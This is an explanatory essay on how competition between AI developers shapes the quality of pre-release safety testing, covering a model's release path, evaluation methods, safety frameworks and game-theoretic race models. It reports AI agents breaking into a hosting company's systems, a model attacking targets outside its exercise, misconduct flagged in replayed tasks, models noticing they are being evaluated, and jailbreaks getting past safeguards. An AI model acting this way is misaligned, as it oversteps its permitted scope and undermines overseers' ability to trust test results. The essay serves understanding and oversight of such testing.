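# How competition between AI developers affects the quality of safety evaluations

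## How frontier AI models are tested before release

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before releasing one, its developer runs safety evaluations, which are structured tests of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives users or oversteps its instructions, and whether people can bypass its safeguards. Outside bodies also run some evaluations, mostly because the developer gives them access. Developers compete for customers and investors, and critics argue that this competition makes the testing worse. Whether they are right depends on what the testing consists of, who does it and what a bad result can change.

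### One model's path to release

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Before the release, in an accident during one of OpenAI's hacking tests, AI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of the agents, but OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks while it tightened security. Staff then suspected that Astra might have a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in OpenAI's safety framework (a developer's published policy on which test results require which safeguards).

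OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes one of the tests that followed. Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and told it to find a way in, without hints. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts noticed that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they had Astra attack the public version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical. In *Path to Astra* (2026), posted two days before launch, OpenAI reported that it had spent several weeks holding back parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

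Outside testers worked on near-final versions of Astra. Apollo Research, a private body that studies deception by AI models, had three days with a near-final checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. On two of those days it could run tests in bulk and read the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic biological risks, also received a version that does not refuse biological requests. Irregular, a security company, set 226 hacking challenges. Astra solved 86 of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved 34. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model's behaviour and how well a monitor could follow its reasoning, but did not complete the part of that work involving long, multi-step tasks. Four more private organisations attacked the safeguards.

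According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the nonprofit got access to OpenAI's flagship model on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI launched the model four days later. The preliminary findings showed that, with one layer of protection switched off, the model rarely refused requests on a test about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them. The public was probably never exposed to this weakness, since every version with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout. Still, OpenAI changed the model before launch because of an outside test, which left SecureBio a week to examine the new versions.

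### What the tests look for

Tests of dangerous abilities measure how much harm a model could do, or help someone do, if nothing held it back. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the techniques that the institute combines. Automated question sets are the cheapest to run. In one, OpenAI asked Astra 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Astra scored about 56%, and a score of 31% would beat roughly four in five expert virologists. In agent tasks, which are longer, the model gets tools and must, for example, retrieve a hidden "flag" from a target computer. AISI also uses red-teaming, in which people try to make a model fail or misbehave, and "uplift" studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have only, for example, a search engine. Uplift studies come closest to measuring real-world risk, but they are so slow that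 AISI cannot run them for every danger. The institute warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

Behavioural tests examine what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. Testers usually observe the model in a fictional situation. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by inserting malicious code into a simulated open-source project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI instead replayed 54,218 real tasks from its own employees, with Astra in place of the original model. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the replays for serious misconduct, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

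A model that recognises a behaviour test may act better or worse than it would in use, a problem that mostly doesn't affect tests of ability. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Because of this and the short window, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about the model either way.

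The third kind of test measures the strength of a model's layers of safeguards. Training teaches the model to refuse, separate programs called classifiers block dangerous exchanges, and staff can suspend accounts. Red-teamers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past these layers, and above all for "universal" jailbreaks that work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned. For Astra, OpenAI gave the four private organisations a feed showing which stage of the defences had blocked each attempt. They found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches, which could also draw on the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing attacks, and the company added mitigations. The comparison is loose because the two groups may have counted different things, but it suggests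 that the information testers have affects which jailbreaks they find.

### Elicitation

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester did not bring the ability out. Testers use elicitation to rule out the second explanation. AISI's methods include rewording prompts, adjusting the model's settings, training it further on similar tasks, breaking its safeguards, and building software around it so that it can use tools or check its own output. Developers can shorten this work by supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse requests.

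How testers score refusals can determine the result of a safety test. Astra scored 63% on a set of 60 questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make biological weapons, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning line. It lost many of the points by refusing to answer, and its score was 90% when refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI reported both scores and relied on the higher, more cautious one, but a tester who had only the lower score could have concluded that the model knew less than experts do.

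Nobody knows how close current elicitation methods come to revealing a model's full capabilities. OpenAI called its own results a lower bound, and AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to match a well-motivated attacker. More thorough testing also takes longer. AISI sorts its testing into tiers, from automated checks that take a few days to expert work that takes several weeks, and starts the deeper tiers when the lighter ones produce worrying results.

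### From a result to a decision

Developers' safety frameworks set out how test results affect a model's release. The testing organisation METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. In a typical framework, the developer describes a way a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by helping a novice make a known pathogen. It sets a threshold of ability at which this becomes realistic and chooses tests that show whether a model is near it. A model that crosses the threshold must have stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve frameworks had such thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven included an intention to elicit a model's full abilities. Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause,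 which lets the developer loosen its safeguards if a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without them.

In OpenAI's framework, a model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" model needs them during development too. Because Astra was rated Critical for hacking, OpenAI encrypted its checkpoints, monitored all of its tool use and stopped any work that did not meet the new rules. An internal report on the safeguards then went to a Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided. Outside testers informed the decision but did not help make it. The same is true at Anthropic. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes outsiders' input as contributing to launch decisions, while the company ran most of the evaluations in-house.

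These decisions can prevent a general release. Anthropic chose not to make an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because its abilities had grown so much, and limited it to a defensive cybersecurity programme with a few partners. But the developer sets the threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the scores, and the science leaves considerable room for judgement. For the most severe biological danger, OpenAI based its provisional warning lines partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said that setting a line was difficult for three of its four tests. Astra scored below the warning line on all four tests.

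### Who tests, and on whose terms

The developer's own staff do most of the testing, since they know the model best and have the most computing power to use on it. Private outside testers include Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular and METR, which is known for measuring how long a software task a model can complete. The two most important government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which began building its testing team in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. The trade outlet Forkast reported that the US government cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for public release in June 2026 under a voluntary framework that includes early access for safety evaluations.

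Developers pay for their own tests, and taxpayers fund those run by AISI and CAISI. Funding for private testing is harder to trace. OpenAI's Astra card describes what the private testers could do and what they found, but not what anyone paid them, so readers cannot judge how much each tester depends on OpenAI's money.

Developers decide whether outside evaluators get access to a model, and often whether they can publish their findings. METR (2026) disclosed at the start of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR said this was because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, which included the model's raw chain of thought. METR also had access to a version of the model without the usual safeguards. Deeper access can therefore come with less freedom to publish. SecureBio published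 its own report on GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the launch. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, while questions remained about the field's independence and the state of its science.

### Five parts of a good evaluation

The quality of a safety evaluation has five parts, and each can fail separately.

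- Time is the length of the testing window, which runs from a tester's first access to the date when findings are due. In a short window, testers fall back on quick automated tests and leave the slow expert work undone.
- Access covers the versions of the model, the tools and the information that a tester can use. A tester who sees only the public version may mistake a well-guarded model for a weak one.
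- Effort in elicitation is the skill, staff and computing power that go into drawing out an ability. A half-hearted attempt produces a low score that looks like safety.
- Independence is the tester's freedom to choose tests, reach conclusions and publish them. A tester who needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model has a reason to soften a finding.
- Power over the decision is the extent to which a bad result can delay, alter or stop a release. Without it, a developer can read an alarming report and launch on schedule.

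Strength in one part of the testing process does not make up for weakness in another. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, AISI found a flaw in its safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw and that its own red-teaming campaigns confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Although an expert, independent tester had found the flaw, the public had only OpenAI's word that it was fixed.

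### The pace of releases in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the market in December 2026, and their competitors include Meta, Amazon and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose tests are described above, release models every few weeks. Anthropic had four launches in twelve weeks. It released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, then published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and GPT-6.2 on 17 November, the date on its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

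A launch does not always mean a full round of new tests. OpenAI skipped the tests for Critical biological ability on GPT-6 Luna because the model had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier ones. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described the approach to safety as largely the same as before. Limited testing is reasonable for a weaker or lightly revised model, and it means that a count of launches overstates testers' workload. The same reasoning does not apply to flagship models, because their ratings can change from one to the next. In September, OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be below its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra, launched eleven weeks later, was above that threshold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

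## The view that competition lowers the quality of testing

A developer that holds back a finished model for another month of tests loses a month of revenue from it, and a rival may launch first. The benefit goes mostly to other people. If the tests find a flaw that would have helped someone build a biological weapon, the people spared are the general public, few of whom are the developer's customers or shareholders. Each developer therefore has a reason to do less testing than the developers as a group, and everyone else, would prefer. Developers may well agree that they would all be better off if everyone tested for longer, but each may still be unwilling to go first.

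Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains by cutting corners whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. People inside the companies describe their own position this way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a 2026 petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow development. The signatories said that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the petition's wording. These people know the pressure at first hand, although blaming rivals also gives a company an excuse for its own pace.

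The petition was about the speed of development in general, but Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, argued specifically that racing creates pressure to deploy systems before anyone has tested them adequately. Many specialists share the worry. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. "Competitive dynamics", which covers races between states as well as companies, tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance that it would lead to a catastrophe within five years at 16.6% if governments and companies took no new measures. They rated five risks above 10% even with practical countermeasures in place, and competitive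 dynamics was not one of them. So they regarded the danger as serious but fairly treatable. A survey of beliefs can't show that the mechanism works as they suppose, however, and examining that requires looking at the models.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the argument an early mathematical form, which later papers on AI races still cite. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

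A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", the loss it suffers from a rival's success. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and the leader has an advantage of Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, but the safer it is, the more it tempts the trailing team to cut safety and overtake it.

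Suppose the leader chooses safety s. If the trailing team accepts defeat, it receives 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e). To overtake, it must make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

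The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is at least e. This matches the paper's result.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. If the trailing team gives up, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Overtaking would require a safety level of 0.2 and give the same expected payoff, so the team gains nothing by it. Had the leader chosen 0.6 instead, giving up would have been worth 0.3 and overtaking almost 0.4, so the trailing team would have overtaken. With enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. The trailing team never wins in either case, but the leader lowers its safety because that team is close enough to overtake it.

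Δ/e is the leader's highest stable level of safety. When e is below 1, lower levels, down to Δ, can also be stable if the leader expects the other team to cut its precautions further. In the first example, the leader could end up anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the overall chance of disaster for any number of teams, depending on what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to a case in which abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions equals the full range of ability.

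| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own ability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More teams raise the chance of disaster throughout the table, because the top two are likely to be closer together, and each team has less chance of winning and so less to lose from a risky strategy. The one exception arises when ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability. If abilities range from 0 to 4 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

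The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, are the safest. Once they learn where they stand, weak teams have a reason to take more risks, or a leader with a rival just behind cuts its precautions. Developers today publish their test scores and can try one another's products, so the bottom row is closest to their situation. It doesn't follow that they should keep their results secret, because secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need, as Armstrong and colleagues note.

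The model is deliberately simple, and its percentages mean little in themselves because nobody knows how to measure e or Δ for a real company. The direction of the effects is still informative. A small lead and a large loss from coming second both reduce safety, even when every team fully understands the danger.

### More firms, and a race that nobody should want to win

In the 2013 model, safety lowers a team's score in the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes the tradeoff in more familiar terms, with firms dividing limited resources, such as computing power and staff, between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

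If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share of them on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes", Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. More firms are usually expected to mean better products for customers. The AGI race is different because the first firm to succeed wins a large prize and a catastrophe would harm everyone.

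The model also has a critical number of firms, below which achieving AGI is worth the risk to the firm that does it. With more firms than that, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms still race.

A firm can rationally join a race to build AGI even if it expects AGI to do it more harm than good, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose every firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, a safe AGI would earn its maker 60, and any AGI has an even chance of being catastrophic. On average, building one is worth 30 − 50 = −20, so a firm with no rivals wouldn't do it. Now suppose four other firms are already racing and one of them is bound to succeed. A firm that stays out still has a 50% chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 50. If it joins and has a one in five chance of being first, it also has a 10% chance of earning 60, which reduces its expected loss to 44, so it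 is better off joining. Dziuda similarly argued that AI executives who warn of disaster still invest billions because their firms would suffer the catastrophe even if they dropped out.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) found that the risk of a shared catastrophe does not deter any player from deploying early, however large the catastrophe. Every player bears the catastrophe no matter who causes it, so the risk counts equally against deploying now and against waiting, and it cancels out when a player compares the two.

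The claim that competition lowers the quality of testing is probably too strong as a general rule. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that decide when to stop developing, cannot restart, and are out of danger once all of them have stopped. In this model, the shared danger restrains the firms. If every firm can see immediately what the others do, the race goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but no further than the point at which a firm would stop if it wrongly assumed that its rival's technology would stay where it is. The race can go beyond that point when firms learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. A developer's caution therefore does more good when others can see it, which is a problem for safety testing because most of it takes place inside the company.

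Several policy results follow from the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and they don't all point towards tighter limits.

- **Commitment.** If one firm can convincingly promise to put more into safety and move more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The promise has to be credible, since rivals have no reason to respond to a slogan.
- **Limits on resources.** More resources per firm always bring AGI forward. Their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms and reverses at the critical number. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers have room to spend on safety as well as speed. A cap on computing power could then backfire.
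- **Fewer firms.** Consolidation can help, and Dziuda suggested combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.
- **A public project.** A government-backed developer that puts safety first could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to be more careful.

Each of these helps only in some circumstances. Bueno de Mesquita also concluded that developers who lobby for regulation are not necessarily acting out of public spirit, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up.

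Researchers disagree about how much one firm's restraint can achieve. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a period of very fast progress, from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it outdoes human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months, while labs bound by a common rule chosen for their joint benefit take 69 months. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under the common rule.

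Gan also separated two causes that the race argument usually treats as one. Each lab wants the prize for arriving first (the contest), and each lab counts only its own part of the danger that its speed creates (the shared hazard). If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the contest explains about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance is 25%, it explains about 44%. Both figures are averages over the two orders in which the causes can be removed.

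Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. Impatience and the shared hazard couldn't account for such a fast race, so Gan set the strength of the contest to the level that would. The paper therefore shows how strong the contest must be if labs race that hard, but it doesn't provide independent evidence that they do.

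### Do people behave this way?

All of these models assume that players work out their best strategy and follow it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play out a race instead. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them. Each participant played the role of a company competing for "technological supremacy".

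In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Two safe players earned 1 point each for the round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, which was much more than players could earn along the way. Tied players split the prize.

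Only a player who won or tied could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

These rules made small risks very tempting. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, against an opponent who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice adds a 10% risk of a setback but raises the player's share of the prize from half to all of it.

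Participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but they weren't. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, also didn't predict their choices in the race.

When the opponent had just made an unsafe choice, a participant's odds of doing the same were about 2.4 times as high, after allowing for the participant's own last choice and position in the race. This fits the race argument, in which one side's cut in safety leads to the other's.

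The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step a participant was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of an unsafe choice. This would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe to 57%. The result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among participants who had just played unsafe while their opponent played safe, the estimate went in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to play unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warned against reading them as cause and effect.

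A larger limitation for the question of competition is that every participant had a rival. The experiment varied the risk but not the competition, so we cannot know from it how often the same people would have chosen the unsafe option without a rival. It still adds to the theory by showing that many people will accept a high personal risk to win a race, and that they follow a rival who takes one.

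### Where the models fit and where they don't

The models usually have a single winner, but in the 2026 AI market several developers have large businesses at once, and a company that loses first place in September can regain it in November. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this corresponds to a low e. A lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.4 when e is 0.5, but complete safety when e is 0.2.

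Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can lead firms to deploy too early or too late. When the first mover has an advantage, firms deploy too early, and this is more likely the more their technologies resemble one another. But being second can also be an advantage, and firms may wait too long in order to free-ride on a rival's experience.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputed that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. It argued that supporters of racing may overestimate what the winner gains, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If that is right, an actor who thought clearly would see that racing is against its own interest. This is a good argument against racing, but it gives little reason to expect careful testing, because the pressure on a developer depends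 on what its managers and investors believe the winner will gain, and they may be wrong. The paper also accepted that those who do race give up some safety to gain an advantage.

The models are also built on the assumption that more safety means less speed, which is only partly true of testing. Outside testers can work on an early version while the developer is still improving the model, as SecureBio did in the autumn with GPT-6.2 Astra, so some testing doesn't lengthen the schedule. Some tests also uncover faults that customers would have complained about, which is one basis for the opposite view, that competition can produce a race to the top. The trade-off is strictest for slow expert work on the final version of a model, with all its safeguards in place, because that work can't begin until the model is nearly ready to sell. If competition does damage testing, the damage will probably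 appear there first.

Perhaps the biggest gap is between "safety" in the models and testing in practice. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that raises s lowers the chance of disaster by exactly that amount. Gan's model treats safety as a general stock of knowledge that research builds up over time, and doesn't distinguish finding a danger from removing it. In practice, a test improves safety only if it reveals a problem and the developer then acts on it. A developer could spend heavily on badly designed tests, or ignore the results of good ones.

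The quality of testing is also harder to see than the speed of release. Anyone can find out when a model launched, but far fewer people can tell whether a low score on a biological test means that the model is harmless or that the developer made little effort to draw out its capabilities. Developers under pressure therefore have good reason to cut back on the parts of testing that outsiders can't check, while keeping up the number of tests. None of the models of competition includes this possibility. If anything, it makes the problem worse than in those models, because a cut that nobody notices doesn't hurt a company's reputation.

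However, developers bear some of the harm themselves. OpenAI, for instance, lost training time on GPT-6 Astra because of the Hugging Face break-in. The argument that others bear the harm is strongest for rare catastrophes and much weaker for faults that would embarrass a developer within a week of launch. Competition therefore probably does more harm to tests for biological weapons than to tests of whether a coding agent deletes its user's files.

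### Four weeks of testing and the next launch

Launch dates give a rough estimate of how much a longer testing period would weaken a developer's position against its rivals, because they show how long the developer has before its main competitor releases a competing model. They are an imperfect substitute for time at the top of a ranking, since a new model does not always take first place.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 thirty days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Anthropic followed with Fable 5.1 after 54 days, or after 15 if one counts Claude Opus 5, which came out in between. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Fable 5.1. Counting Google's models could only shorten these gaps.

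If Anthropic had delayed Fable 5 by four weeks for extra tests and OpenAI had kept to its schedule, Fable 5 would have come out two days before GPT-5.6 instead of thirty. The same delay to GPT-5.6 would have taken up about half of the 54 days before Fable 5.1 and put its launch 13 days after Opus 5. Fable 5.1, if also delayed by four weeks, would have come out 26 days after Astra instead of two days before it. These are serious losses for a company that expects to earn most from a model while it is the newest on the market.

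They also describe the worst case, in which all four weeks are added to the existing schedule. Developers do sometimes accept a delay, as OpenAI did to strengthen GPT-6 Astra's safeguards while Anthropic was about to launch.

How far a company falls behind by delaying a launch depends almost entirely on whether its competitors delay too. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both delayed every model by four weeks, the gaps between their launches would have stayed the same, and neither would have lost time to the other. Customers would have waited longer, however, and other companies would have had an extra month to catch up.

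## The views that competition can help, or that other limits matter more

In most race models, safety only slows a developer down. But careful testing might also attract staff, customers and good press, which would give a developer a selfish reason to do it and its rivals a reason to copy it. People who expect this call it a race to the top. Others doubt that competition matters much either way. They think safety tests would be poor even if there were only one developer and it was in no hurry, because some dangers are very hard to measure, good tests are expensive and few people know how to run them.

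### The case for a race to the top

The best-known advocate of the race to the top is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the company's aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains the mechanism and discusses hiring at most length. Many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because of some safety practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also adopt any safety technique that a company publishes. Amodei compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it, and he thinks people underestimate it.

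If competition improves safety testing, it probably does so best through hiring. Customers can't easily tell how thorough a test was, but experienced researchers have a better chance of finding out because they know people in the field and can ask in interviews. A developer with a reputation for weak tests might therefore lose the researchers it most wants, even if its sales don't fall.

Several practices have spread in roughly the way Amodei describes. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. According to METR, sixteen companies promised to do the same at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the think tank GovAI counted eleven companies besides Anthropic that had a framework by March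 2026. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such documents by law. Anthropic also turned on stricter safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers that block help with biological and chemical weapons, and it says some other companies have introduced similar ones.

The fastest case came in September 2026. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with almost as much access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on 12 September. An open letter published six days later, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), linked to calls for such evaluators from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceX and Microsoft.

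The order of events fits Amodei's theory, but other factors also contributed. The Seoul promises came out of an international summit. The September calls came weeks after the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the industry. By mid-October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies had also pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Some companies didn't follow at all. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

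A practice can also lose substance as it spreads. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but concluded that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Several of the frameworks METR compared did not state an intention to draw out a model's full abilities. Recruits and journalists can easily see that a framework or partnership exists, which may be why these spread faster than the work behind them.

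Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and offers the race to the top as a way to counteract it, but he doesn't claim that the race to the top wins. He also admits to a tension in Anthropic's strategy, since a careful company has the most influence when it is ahead, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Both essays propose that developers slow down together with help from governments, which would hardly be necessary if competition over safety were strong enough by itself.

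### An objection to companies setting the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that AI companies are in a race to the bottom and accepted that he means what he writes, but objected to letting the companies decide how to escape the race. Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way.

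Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework implied that the company would pause development if it couldn't keep risks at an acceptable level. It then dropped the commitment, arguing that a pause would leave it behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely and came to see the new version as more honest. But they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises, in which case imitation could lower safety standards as well as raise them. The same revision added a promise to make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar, which Williams and Freund welcomed as support for a race to the top.

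Karpf was especially sceptical about embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, evaluators might end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company's fraud came to light.

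Karpf and Amodei may be closer on self-regulation than Karpf suggested. Karpf took Amodei to be asking people to trust the industry to regulate itself, but Amodei's November essay warned against that and set out principles for legislation, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. They still differ over whether the industry should help to shape the rules. None of this contradicts the evidence that good practices spread, but it raises doubts about how long they last once they become expensive.

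### Tests that models outgrow

Even if the race to the top made every developer want to test well, they would learn little from many of the available tests. A benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, stops being informative when every new model passes it. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer use those tests to argue that a model posed little risk, but passing them wasn't strong evidence of high risk either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

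Frontier models score highly on routine hacking tests, according to Axios' July 2026 article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, suspected that when every model scores 95%, developers may be training on the benchmark itself. Cisco built its own test because it had no better way to measure its new security models.

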